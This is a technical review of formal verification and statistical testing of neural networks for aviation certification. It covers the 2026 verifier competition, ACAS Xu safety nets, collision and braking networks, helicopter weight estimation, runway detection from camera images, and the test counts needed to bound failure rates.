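| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | What the questions cover | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The whole state space | 1.5 minutes | 6 | 6 | 0 |
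| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Stated conditions, once the full range | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Mostly changes around one input | 6 minutes | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Digit and photo classifiers (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | Changes around one image | 30 seconds | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Photo classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Changes around one image | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
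| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Small ranges of the inputs | 17 minutes | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Classifiers trained to be provable | Not stated | Thousands | Changes around one image | 6 minutes | 27 | 11 | 22 |

In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. But 1,182 of those answers were refutations, and nearly a third of all the questions concern two small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each.

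The questions aren't a random sample either, and the selection often makes them harder. The CIFAR-100 set leaves out images for which a basic linear relaxation gives a proof. The set in the last row was chosen to include questions that α,β-CROWN had not settled in 1,000 seconds. Before that selection, α,β-CROWN was run on 60,000 questions about the same six networks, and only 5% were still open after 1,000 seconds.

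Two people at Stony Brook University used an AI coding assistant to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second with 3,108 questions settled. A competitive verifier evidently no longer takes many years to build. But a company that wants certification credit has to show that its verifier is sound, and eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or unsupported. Counterexamples are easy to check independently, but proofs are harder, and the organisers hope eventually to require tools to write proofs in a form that another program can check.

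### Which kind of property the large networks satisfy

In the table, the questions about a whole state space concern networks with a few thousand parameters and at most six inputs. For the image classifiers, with up to millions of parameters and thousands of inputs, every question is about local robustness. The same is true of the competition's largest network, VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each question about it concerns changes to the pixels of one chosen image.

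The range of inputs covered by a proof can be tiny. In one set of verification questions about indoor robots, the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by around 0.00025 degrees. A successful proof shows that the network gives the same answer throughout that movement, but not what happens if the robot moves a centimetre or looks at another object.

The number of parameters matters less than the number of inputs. The image generators in the table have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 questions about them. Those questions cover only small ranges of the inputs. The competition also includes questions about the whole input range of some networks with up to 67 million parameters, but these networks are artificial and have two inputs and mostly zero weights.

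Local proofs could be combined into a proof for the whole domain if their neighbourhoods covered every possible input. Ten neighbourhoods of width 0.1 would cover the lever's travel. Five inputs scaled the same way would need 100,000 neighbourhoods, which is feasible if each proof takes a second or less. For 3,072 inputs, the number needed has 3,073 digits. Engineers can prove local robustness for each of their test images, but they can't extend the result to all images this way.

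Local robustness also often fails, even on networks trained for it. One of the networks behind the last row of the table classifies 57% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stays correct for only 35% of the test images when each pixel can change by up to 8 steps on a 0 to 255 scale.

In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) judged formal verifiers too slow for real aerospace networks and limited to small, simple designs with ReLUs. They chose a statistical method for their own application, landing an aircraft by camera. Their judgment about supported designs is out of date, since the 2026 competition includes deep convolutional networks and vision transformers, which are more complex designs used for images. They also objected that most methods deal with noise in individual pixels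 and miss changes in brightness or scale. Local proofs about large networks still mostly cover pixel noise, so they don't refute this objection.

The network that estimates stopping distance has only four inputs, which makes it much closer to ACAS Xu than to an image classifier. If it is also similar in size to the ACAS Xu networks, current tools could probably determine whether it meets the 400-metre requirement over its whole operational design domain.

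A requirement that hotter brakes must never shorten the estimate is harder to check, because it compares two runs of the network. The competition's standard format for questions couldn't express this directly until a new version came out in 2026. One of the new sets of questions applies that version to ACAS Xu networks.

Engineers could also try to prove that the stopping-distance estimate always stays within 5% of a trusted physical model. Most verifiers are built for linear constraints, and physical models are usually nonlinear, so the engineers could divide the domain into small regions and replace the model in each with a linear formula. Before starting the proof, they would need to bound the error of each formula and subtract it from the 5%. The competition includes questions of this form about a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, where the output must stay within a fixed margin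 of a linear formula.

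## Case studies of networks with a few numerical inputs

Several aerospace companies and research institutes have applied these methods to networks that could run on an aircraft or support its maintenance. They made the most progress where the network approximates an existing table, because the table can serve as a complete requirement.

### Proving that a network agrees with a table

The standard for ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, includes the tables in which the system looks up its advice. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues therefore treated the tables as the requirement in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). Katz and colleagues had checked ten properties on the prototype networks, but Damour and colleagues considered these insufficient for certification because they had no explicit link to the standard.

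The tables give a score for each advisory at particular distances, directions and headings. These input values divide the input space into boxes. With three inputs, each box has eight corners, and the tables have an entry for each. For each box, a verifier works out which advisories the network could give anywhere inside it. The network passes if each of those advisories is also the tables' advisory at one or more corners.

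Suppose the tables advise a strong left turn at all eight corners. The network passes only if it advises that turn throughout the box. If the network fails or the verifier's result is inconclusive, the aircraft also carries the table entries for that box. These stored entries are called a "safety net". In flight, a conventional program checks whether the current encounter lies in one of the stored boxes. If it does, the system uses the table entries. Otherwise, it uses the network.

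When a proof fails, engineers normally can't show that the network meets the requirement. With a safety net, a failed proof only means that the aircraft needs some memory to store part of the original table. Even a poor network can be safe in this design, but the aircraft may have to store so much of the table that the network isn't worth using.

Damour and colleagues tried to verify networks with about 12,000 to 45,000 weights. They first ran DeepPoly, a fast but incomplete verifier, which took about 15 minutes per network. They then ran the solvers Reluplex and Planet on the boxes that DeepPoly left undecided, which took 48 to 63 hours. The difficult boxes were those in which ACAS Xu commands a turn, where a mistake would matter most.

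*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that the best two networks agreed with the tables 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. These rates are less impressive than they sound, because a program that always answered "clear of conflict" would agree with the tables 95% of the time when the other aircraft is more than 10,000 feet away. At distances below 5,000 feet, only 15% of the entries are "clear of conflict", and the networks agreed with the tables less often at short range. The safety argument therefore depends on the stored boxes, not on the agreement rate.

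### What the box proofs leave open

The analysis covered 304,000 boxes. Damour and colleagues kept the number this low by considering only encounters in which the aircraft have already lost vertical separation, and by fixing the two aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second, or about 260 and 245 knots. They say these speeds are the worst case most of the time, because the advice is similar at lower speeds, but that doesn't prove the results hold at other speeds. If both speeds could vary, there would be about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. At the same pace, the slow solvers would need eight months or more on the same computer. Engineers could divide the work among many computers, since each box is a separate problem, but five-dimensional boxes would probably be harder to verify than three-dimensional ones.

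The proofs also allow some disagreement with the tables. In 87% of the boxes, the tables give a single advisory, and the network has to match it. In the rest, the advisories at the corners differ, and the network can match any of them. If some corners have strong left and others strong right, the network could advise a right turn very close to a strong left corner and still pass. The original system interpolates the costs between corners, so its advisory at that point might be different.

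Damour and colleagues supplemented the proofs by comparing the hybrid system with the real tables in simulated encounters, because they thought the network's lack of transparency might call for additional assurance. The box proofs are only part of their full argument for certification, which has 120 elements. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) developed an argument for the same system based on drafts of ED-324/ARP6983. Some of them sit on the committee writing that standard, but they caution that this is their own interpretation and that the final text may require changes.

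### Checking every grid point instead

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, published by the German Aerospace Center in August 2026, uses the same hybrid design without a verifier. A program runs the network on every combination of input values in the table, compares its advice with the table's, and stores an entry wherever they differ. The study covers two simplified open-source systems: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents.

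| | HCAS | VCAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs to each network | 3 | 4 |
| Hidden layers | 3 layers of 100 units | 5 layers of 100 units |
| Weights in each network | about 21,000 | about 42,000 |
| Grid points checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Handled by the networks | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored as table entries | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
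| Memory for the stored entries | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

This is exhaustive testing, which is possible because the grid is finite. The result is as certain as a proof at the grid points, but it doesn't cover the points between them. An exhaustive check of the lever network at 51 evenly spaced positions would have missed its spike. A proof over the box from 0.60 to 0.62 would have failed, and the system would have used stored entries there.

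The German design avoids such spikes by rounding each measured encounter to the nearest grid point before running the network, so the network never runs between grid points. In the lever example, a position of 0.613 would become 0.62, where the network is correct. Cofer also lists this kind of rounding among the tools for simple systems, since it can limit or eliminate the problem of how a network behaves between its training examples.

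But rounding introduces its own errors. The directions in HCAS are 9 degrees apart, and its grid has no distances between 5,000 and 7,000 feet, so the system treats an intruder 5,900 feet away as if it were 5,000 feet away. The original tables would interpolate and might give different advice. Somebody would still have to show that the rounded advice is safe, and the study leaves extending the result from points to continuous ranges for future work. A box proof is the stronger result because it covers the continuous ranges directly.

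### What the simplified tables leave out

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* compares its memory totals with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X needs. That comparison is misleading because HCAS and VCAS are simplified systems with far fewer states. A plain list with one byte for each grid point would take about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the hybrid versions use. The paper estimates that more compact storage could reduce the hybrid VCAS to about 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte could also halve the plain list. At this scale, engineers could install the table itself on the aircraft and would not need to certify a network.

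The networks would have to prove their worth on the full tables, and the simplified ones omit a lot:

- HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, while the standard covers speeds up to 600 knots.
- HCAS ends at a distance of 56,000 feet, compared with about 85,000 feet in the standard, and has no vertical dimension.
- VCAS limits climb and descent rates to 6,000 feet per minute, compared with 10,000.
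- Both reduce the previous advisory to a single number, without the details of how the two aircraft are coordinating.

The study estimates that comparable grids for the full systems would have about 1.2 billion points for each part of ACAS Xu and 130 million for each part of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. Checking them looks feasible, since HCAS takes about 20 microseconds per encounter on an ordinary processor, and at that speed 1.2 billion points would take less than seven hours. We can't tell how many entries the aircraft would have to store, because a richer table is harder to imitate. The study presents its results as a demonstration of the method, not as a size estimate for a certified system.

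### Using a physical model as the reference

The reference can also be a physical model, since aviation companies are developing many networks as fast substitutes for slow simulations. Airbus researchers have studied this for braking distance, where the dangerous error is an underestimate, so the network must never give a shorter distance than the physical model.

If the model and the network are both monotonic, engineers don't need to put the model into a verifier to prove that the network never underestimates the braking distance. Monotonic here means that a higher speed, a greater mass or hotter brakes never shorten the distance. Suppose a box covers speeds from 100 to 105 knots and masses from 60 to 62 tonnes, with the other inputs fixed. The model's longest distance in the box must occur at 105 knots and 62 tonnes, and the network's shortest estimate must occur at 100 knots and 60 tonnes.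 If the model's longest distance is 980 metres and the network's shortest estimate is at least that, the network can't underestimate the distance anywhere in the box. This one comparison replaces every test in the box, and engineers can repeat it for the remaining boxes.

Developers can make the network monotonic by allowing no negative weights on the connections between units, so that raising an input never lowers any unit's output. This restriction makes it less flexible, and the method also requires the network to overestimate by some margin. For example, if the model gives 900 metres at the lower corner of the box, the network has to overestimate by at least 80 metres there. Smaller boxes reduce the margin but require more runs of the model. The proof also assumes that the model is monotonic and correct.

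### Remaining useful life of bearings

EASA and Collins Aerospace studied a network with no such reference in their joint project ForMuLA ("Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance"). The network estimates how much longer mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error would not directly affect an aircraft in flight.

In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) turned general expectations about the estimate of remaining life into mathematical properties. Stability means that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the estimate. Robustness concerns unusual inputs, such as those near the edge of the operational design domain. Monotonicity means that when the readings trend steadily, the estimate moves in the expected direction.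 None of these properties specifies the correct remaining life, so a network could have all of them and still be badly wrong.

The network receives a series of readings over time, so it has at least 400 inputs, many more than ACAS Xu. This makes box-by-box proof infeasible. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) presents the network as a problem for other researchers, and the verification competition uses it for its questions about the remaining life of aircraft parts.

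Kirov and colleagues replaced each whole-domain property with a set of local ones, each covering the region around a point in the test data. They used abstract interpretation to prove as many of these as possible, and simulation to search for counterexamples. These regions don't cover the whole domain, so the engineers' confidence in the rest depends on how representative the test data are. A mathematical bound on the error of approximating whole-domain properties with local ones would close this gap, but Kirov and colleagues leave that for future work.

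EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023) concludes that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of the agency's objectives for learned components, but that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs. It doesn't recommend any particular tool or method. EASA's participation makes the project more relevant to certification than a study by a company alone, but the agency was exploring what the methods could do and wasn't approving a product.

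### Boeing's collision networks

*Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) studies a Boeing network that helps an aircraft land at an airport without a control tower. Its eight inputs are the position (two coordinates), heading and speed of the aircraft and of another vehicle. The network has about 18,000 weights and two hidden layers of 128 units each. It outputs the probability of a collision, and the aircraft abandons the landing if this exceeds 0.75.

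The team used Venus, a sound and complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, on 50 simulated encounters in which the network had correctly predicted a collision and 50 in which it had correctly predicted none. For each encounter, Venus checked whether altering all eight inputs by up to a given amount could change the network's decision. With alterations of up to 1.5, the decision stayed the same in all 50 safe encounters and in 45 of the 50 collisions. Each check took less than a second.

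Kouvaros and colleagues suspect that the network was right to change its answer in some of the five failures, because the changed inputs turned a collision into an encounter in which the aircraft could safely land. When they varied one input at a time by up to 1, the network was most sensitive to the other vehicle's speed, with three failures compared with one for each other input. They give a similar explanation for this, that a slower vehicle might no longer be in the aircraft's path. Engineers can't tell which failures are faults without knowing the right answer for each changed encounter, which local robustness doesn't provide.

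The paper also doesn't explain what a change of 1.5 means physically. The same number applies to positions, headings and speeds, so it's hard to compare with a real sensor's errors. Because the team chose only encounters that the network had classified correctly, the results don't show how often the network misses a collision.

This network is about the same size as an ACAS Xu prototype, and Venus could probably have proved properties over much larger ranges of inputs. But the engineers had no table of correct decisions against which to verify the network over its whole input domain. The labels came from simulation runs in which the other vehicle moved partly at random.

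Liu, Cofer and Osipychev (2023), in *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou*, chose a different kind of property for another Boeing network. They stated what the aircraft should do in certain types of encounter and used the verifier Marabou to check every encounter of each type. In one case, they found, as expected, that the network always turns away from the intruder when the two aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart.

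In another case, Cofer reports that formal verification revealed unintended behaviour: the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. The counterexample showed the engineers where the network needed more training, which is useful whether or not a certification authority accepts the proofs. A test with an oncoming intruder at that distance might also have found the fault, so the case doesn't show that proof finds faults that requirements-based testing would miss.

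The successful proof also doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because an aircraft can turn away too slowly. Like most verifiers, Marabou handles only linear constraints, so it can't directly check a requirement about the distance between the aircraft after the turn.

Cofer describes a related demonstration in which a monitor predicts the paths of both aircraft, assesses the network's plan, and can switch to a backup planner, so the system doesn't depend on the network always being right. The team tested this system with a deliberately defective network. Like the stored boxes for ACAS Xu, the backup limits the effect of a bad network, but the monitor has to detect a bad plan in flight, while the box proofs identify the unreliable regions beforehand.

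### Estimating a helicopter's weight

Helicopters have no sensor that weighs them, so operators use a cautious estimate. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network from Airbus Helicopters and the French research institute ONERA that estimates a helicopter's weight during takeoff. Its 350 inputs are the values of 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 moments half a second apart. The team assumed software level C.

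There is no known formula that relates these parameters to the weight, so the team says they can't specify the expected output for a given input. Their main requirements are statistical. For example, the average error has to be below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight. It was 1.9% on 2,110 test samples that the team had not used for training. Assuming that these samples are representative, the team also calculated with 99% confidence that the average error over all takeoffs in the operational design domain is below 2%.

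Even with an average error of 1.9%, the network's weight estimate could be off by 30% on one takeoff in 500, if the error were about 1.8% on all the others. No verifier can rule this out, because the helicopter's true weight cannot be calculated from the network's inputs.

The team did use formal methods for a narrower requirement, that no intermediate result may exceed the range that the software allows for it. The original network was hard to bound because it combines each new reading with a stored value, which could keep growing. The engineers changed the network so that the main quantities in this step always lie between 0 and 1:

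new stored value = (number from 0 to 1) × (old stored value) + (number from 0 to 1) × (number from 0 to 1)

The stored value starts at 0 and each step adds at most 1, so it can't exceed 25 after 25 steps, whatever the inputs. The team used a tool that automatically tracks such ranges through the whole network. They also limited the size of the weights and required the software to work for any weights within that limit, so that engineers could retrain the network without changing the code.

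Another requirement limited the effect of rounding. For all inputs in the domain, the output must change by less than 0.001 when every input changes by the smallest amount the computer can represent. The team checked this with samples and a statistical calculation, not with a proof that covers the whole domain. They also tested whether the network on the avionics computer gave exactly the same outputs as the trained one. It did in eight of nine configurations, and the exception used a processor instruction that rounds differently. A proof about the trained network would not automatically have applied to that version.

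Valot and colleagues therefore used proof to show that the software can't overflow, and testing to show that its estimates are accurate enough. The overflow proof resembles what Airbus and Dassault Aviation already do with conventional code. Accuracy is difficult to show for learned components, and the team relied entirely on data to do it.

### What the successful cases have in common

The strongest results come from networks with three or four varying inputs and tens of thousands of weights. Their small size and limited input ranges make it feasible to examine the whole domain, but that doesn't guarantee a proof of correctness. Boeing's landing network is also small, and Venus resolved every query about it in under a second, yet nobody proved that its decisions are correct. The ACAS Xu work also has a reference table, which comes close to providing the complete requirements needed under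 DO-333. Engineers can search directly for unintended behaviour, since any advice that differs from the table counts as unintended.

For networks that approximate a lookup table with a few numerical inputs, there is a reasonable case that a proof over boxes of input values could replace tests of the network against the table. The proof could also replace the search for unintended behaviour that structural coverage was meant to support. The program that chooses between the network and the table's stored entries would still need ordinary testing and coverage analysis.

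But a company that has a complete reference often doesn't need a network. Cofer places ACAS Xu among the applications that have alternatives to machine learning, and thinks these are the ones where engineers may be able to show the absence of unintended behaviour. The helicopter network is more useful because nobody has a formula for the weight, but its accuracy can't be proved for the same reason.

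The researchers in these studies chose the properties and input ranges themselves, and most of them helped develop the networks or the methods. Several worked on more than one study, including Cofer, who worked on both the Marabou analysis and the bearing network. Such studies can show that a method works on a particular network, but not how often it would fail on networks that nobody chose to write about. Independent teams can repeat some of the work because the German Aerospace Center published its networks and code, and Liu and colleagues published their network and verification scripts. Damour and colleagues didn't release the details needed to reproduce their results.

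None of the studies had one team apply proof and another apply requirements-based testing to the same network, and then compared the faults they found. Proof can examine inputs that tests miss, but without that comparison we don't know how many dangerous faults a company would catch or overlook by replacing testing with proof.

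## Camera-based networks and the limits of writing requirements over pixels

The networks with the strongest proofs so far take only a few numbers as input, but many of the functions aviation companies most want to build with neural networks depend on a camera, such as finding the runway or spotting other aircraft. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight control software, studied both functions in joint projects. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) explain in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that they chose visual traffic detection for the second project because it could improve safety, is about as complex as the products they expect to see, and could make more autonomous aircraft possible.

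### Why nobody can write the requirement

A proof needs a set of inputs, X, and a set of acceptable outputs, Y. For the stopping-distance network, X is a range for each of the four inputs. For a runway detector, engineers would like to prove that the network draws a correct box around the runway in every image that shows one. X would have to contain "all images in pixel space that look like a runway", as Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) put it in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. Nobody has a formula for that set. Y is also hard to define, because the correct box depends on where the runway is in each image.

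The set of images in which each pixel can take any value from black to white is well defined but useless, because nearly all of them are random speckle with no right answer. Even at 8 by 16 pixels, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible greyscale images. To narrow the set to images of runways, engineers would need an exact rule for recognising a runway, and they want a network because they lack such a rule.

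Engineers can state the requirement in terms of the aircraft's position, though. *LARD 2.0* (2026), an expanded public dataset of runway images, describes its operational design domain partly as a cone of positions along the approach to the runway. People can understand a requirement about that cone and trace it to the needs of the aircraft. But a verifier can't use it without a mapping from positions to pixels, which also depends on sunlight, haze, tyre marks and dirt on the lens. Researchers have either avoided that mapping or replaced it with a simplified model.

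### Proofs about small changes to one image

Engineers usually avoid defining what a runway looks like by starting from an image in which the runway's position is known. If the image becomes slightly brighter, the runway is still in the same place, so the right answer doesn't change. They can then try to prove local robustness around that image.

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) extended this idea to networks that draw boxes. Like the runway sign monitor, it measures the overlap between two boxes as their shared area divided by the total area they cover. A detection passes if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5. Most verifiers can't check the overlap directly because it isn't linear, so the method uses two steps. An existing verifier first calculates a range for each edge of the box, and a separate calculation then finds the worst overlap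 that these ranges allow.

Suppose the true box runs from 0 to 10 in both directions, and the verifier shows that each edge of the network's box could be up to 1 too far inside. The smallest possible box runs from 1 to 9, with an area of 64, so the worst overlap is 64 ÷ 100 = 0.64 and the detection passes. Simple interval arithmetic would treat the shared area and the box's own area as independent, so it would combine a shared area of 64 with a box area of 100. That gives 64 ÷ (100 + 100 − 64) = 0.47, and the proof would fail. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by showing that the overlap always improves as any edge moves towards its true position. The worst case therefore has each edge at one end of its range, which leaves at most 16 boxes to check.

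The method was tested on 40 synthetic LARD images of one airport, Reykjavík Domestic, in clear weather and about 0.3 to 1.1 nautical miles from the runway. The network has only six layers, but its published design implies about 17 million weights and more than 900,000 ReLUs, compared with 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu prototype. The changes to the images were small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, the largest noise was about half a step on the usual 0-to-255 scale, and the largest brightness change was about five steps.

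Cohen and colleagues describe stability of this kind as a minimal requirement, and a successful proof leaves much unverified. A box of the right size can be off by a third of its width and still have an overlap of 0.5. The method also assumes that the change never moves the true box, so it doesn't cover any movement of the camera.

Brightness is easier to verify than noise because it changes every pixel by the same amount. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) adds an input layer in which a single extra number controls the brightness of the whole image, so an ordinary verifier can check brightness and noise together. Contrast is harder because it multiplies the pixel values, which is linear only if engineers fix either the image or the amount of contrast.

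*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) deals with homographies, which describe how the image of a flat surface changes when the camera moves or turns. To make the problem small enough for current verifiers, the study shrinks the LARD images to 32 by 32 pixels and reduces the task to deciding whether a runway is visible, rather than locating it. A runway counts as visible if it fills more than 25 pixels and as absent if it fills less than one, and the study ignores the cases in between. Because a runway grows in the image as the aircraft approaches, the ignored cases include those in which a real detector would first have to detect it.

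Engineers learn more about each test image from a local proof, but they still have to choose the images and assume, without proof, that these represent everything the camera will see. Testing alone relies on the same assumption.

### Proofs about images from a generator

A second neural network can supply the link between position and pixels. The taxiing study by Katz, Corso and colleagues did this for a network that steers a Cessna along a runway at 5 metres per second, using a camera on the wing. (Sydney Katz, one of its lead authors, is not the Katz who led the work on Reluplex.)

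The team collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each with a known distance from the centreline and a known heading, and used them to train a generator, a network that turns those two numbers into a picture of the runway. Two further inputs account for other differences between images, such as how much of a painted dash is visible. The team then joined the generator to the steering network. The combined network takes four numbers instead of an image, so a proof over the whole input range is feasible again.

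They divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated the lowest and highest steering angles possible in each. They used these angles and the aircraft's equations of motion to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. If it starts within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of the runway's direction, it reaches a small area near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there. The analysis was inconclusive for an aircraft that starts near the edge and points outwards.

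This result is much closer to a real safety requirement than local robustness is, because it concerns where the aircraft goes. But it holds only for images that the generator can produce. To check how realistic these are, Katz and colleagues measured the difference between each training image and the most similar generated one. They found mostly small differences but consider an exact match unlikely, so strictly speaking, the proof probably doesn't cover even the generator's own training images.

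The set of pictures is also narrow. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists simplifications that made the proof feasible. The team reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 by 16, which cuts each image from 216,000 numbers to 128, and replaced the original generator with a smaller imitation. They also excluded the outer fifth of the range of the two extra inputs, because the generator often produced flawed pictures there. All the images show the same 200-metre stretch of runway, and the team left other weather and times of day for future work.

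### Proofs about images from an ideal camera

In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) model the camera with geometry because, they argue, learned camera models are tested only on samples and can't be guaranteed accurate. Their runway consists of two edge lines, 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long, seen through an ideal pinhole camera. Each pixel in the 16 by 16 image is 1 if an edge line crosses it and 0 if not.

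A line crosses a pixel if it crosses one of the pixel's four sides. ReLU units can carry out this check, so Santa Cruz and Shoukry build the camera itself as a neural network with hand-set weights. Perspective involves division, which a ReLU network can't reproduce exactly, so they describe the aircraft's state by the points in the image where the ends of the runway appear. They then join the camera network to the network that controls the landing.

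An ordinary verifier checks the combined network one region at a time. Each of the 4,096 regions took 76 seconds on average, so checking all of them would take about three and a half days. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the network was safe, but they checked only a modest property, that the aircraft would not reach one particular unsafe state within 20 steps, or two seconds of flight. In that state, the aircraft is 800 metres from the runway at an altitude of 200 metres with a pitch angle of 57 degrees. They define stronger properties, such as touching down before the end of the runway, but don't verify them in this example.

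A camera model built from geometry avoids the question of whether a learned generator is accurate, but it assumes that the aircraft's camera behaves like the ideal one. The model has no image noise, and it leaves out runway markings, shadows and everything else near the runway. Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge the lack of noise and warn that the number of pixels limits the method. Their camera model needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each edge line, or about 35,000 in total for their tiny image. An image of 256 by 256 pixels would need about nine million.

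Researchers were still working on both kinds of model in 2026, for example in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) and *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026).

### Estimating the failure rate by testing

Testing avoids the specification problem because a person can mark the runway in each image without defining a runway in terms of pixels. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), engineers often assure a neural network only by evaluating it on data held out of training. The paper adds that DO-178C treats testing as only one part of verification, because tests can't show the absence of errors. Tests can, however, establish a likely upper bound on the error rate.

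If a network fails each test with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This is about 5% when p is 3/n, so after n tests without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n.

The table's last column shows how long the tests would take if each were a real landing, at 400 landings a week. That is roughly the number of flights Durand and colleagues give for the cargo airline run by Xwing, which developed their runway detector.

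| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests needed | Time at 400 landings a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.4 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 14 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1,400 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 144,000 years |

Showing that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 tests if none fail, but about 474,000 if one fails. If the engineers retrain the network after that failure, they have a new network and, strictly speaking, have to start testing again.

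### Why thousands of images may amount to nine tests

The calculation assumes the tests are independent. Durand and colleagues set aside 3,488 real images from only nine flights for the final test of their detector. If every image were an independent test and the network got all of them right, the failure probability per image would be below about one in 1,200. But images from the same landing share a runway, weather and light. If we count each flight as one test, nine flights without a failure show only that the failure probability per landing is below 28%, while the requirement was one in 10,000.

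Durand and colleagues therefore estimate the failure probability in simulation, where running more landings takes only computer time. Their method fits a statistical model of where the detector fails, uses it to choose informative conditions for the next simulated test, and weights the results by how often each condition should occur in service. The method needs far fewer tests than random sampling, but its estimate depends on how realistic the simulator is and on whether the statistical model is right about conditions that nobody simulated. They stopped one example early, after 33 rounds, with an estimated 5.8 failures per 1,000 approaches, 58 times the limit. One remedy they suggest is to use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway.

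Tests also have to be representative, with each condition appearing about as often as it does in service. If the network always fails in a certain kind of low winter sun that affects one landing in 100,000, a set of 10,000 randomly chosen landings would have about a 90% chance of containing no such case.

Checking that data are representative is difficult in itself. In *MLEAP*, a research project for EASA, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tried a range of methods for assessing whether data are complete and representative. They found that most weren't designed to measure these properties directly, and that all of them needed careful interpretation by experts. A company can reduce the problem by limiting where it uses the network. Xwing trained its detector on every runway it expected to use, including those at the 65 airports its airline served, so unfamiliar runways should be rare, but unfamiliar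 weather and light remain possible.

### From errors per image to failures per flight hour

Safety requirements usually limit failures per flight or per flight hour, but engineers often measure a network's errors per image. A camera network that processes ten images a second produces 36,000 outputs an hour. If one in 100,000 is wrong, the network averages about one wrong output every three hours. How much this matters depends on whether the rest of the system acts on a single wrong output.

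*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives an example in which a taxiing aircraft uses a camera to recognise "no entry" signs. The system may miss a sign in at most two of 10,000 taxi operations. It examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. If errors in different images were independent, a system whose network missed the sign in 10% of images would still meet this limit, missing the sign in about five of 100,000 operations.

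Successive images are nearly identical, though, so glare that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, the network gets all 12 images right or all 12 wrong. The system would then miss the sign in 10% of operations, about 2,000 times as often as if the errors were independent, even though the error rate per image is the same.

Pai recognises that the images aren't independent. Pai uses the calculation to set requirements and says that engineers must verify the system on realistic, dependent data, so they can't rely on the error rate per image alone. To show directly that the system misses a sign in no more than two of 10,000 operations, they would need about 15,000 operations without a miss. Pai also calculates that measuring the network's own error rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with 99.9% confidence, takes up to 26,393 independent images.

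### How far statistical evidence can go

Supporters of statistical evidence argue that it is the only realistic option for perception. Levy and Perl (2026) say in *Bounding the Black Box* that exact proof becomes impractical for networks with more than a few thousand units, while statistical methods work on networks of any design. Local proofs now work on much larger networks, but their argument still holds for whole-domain proofs about images.

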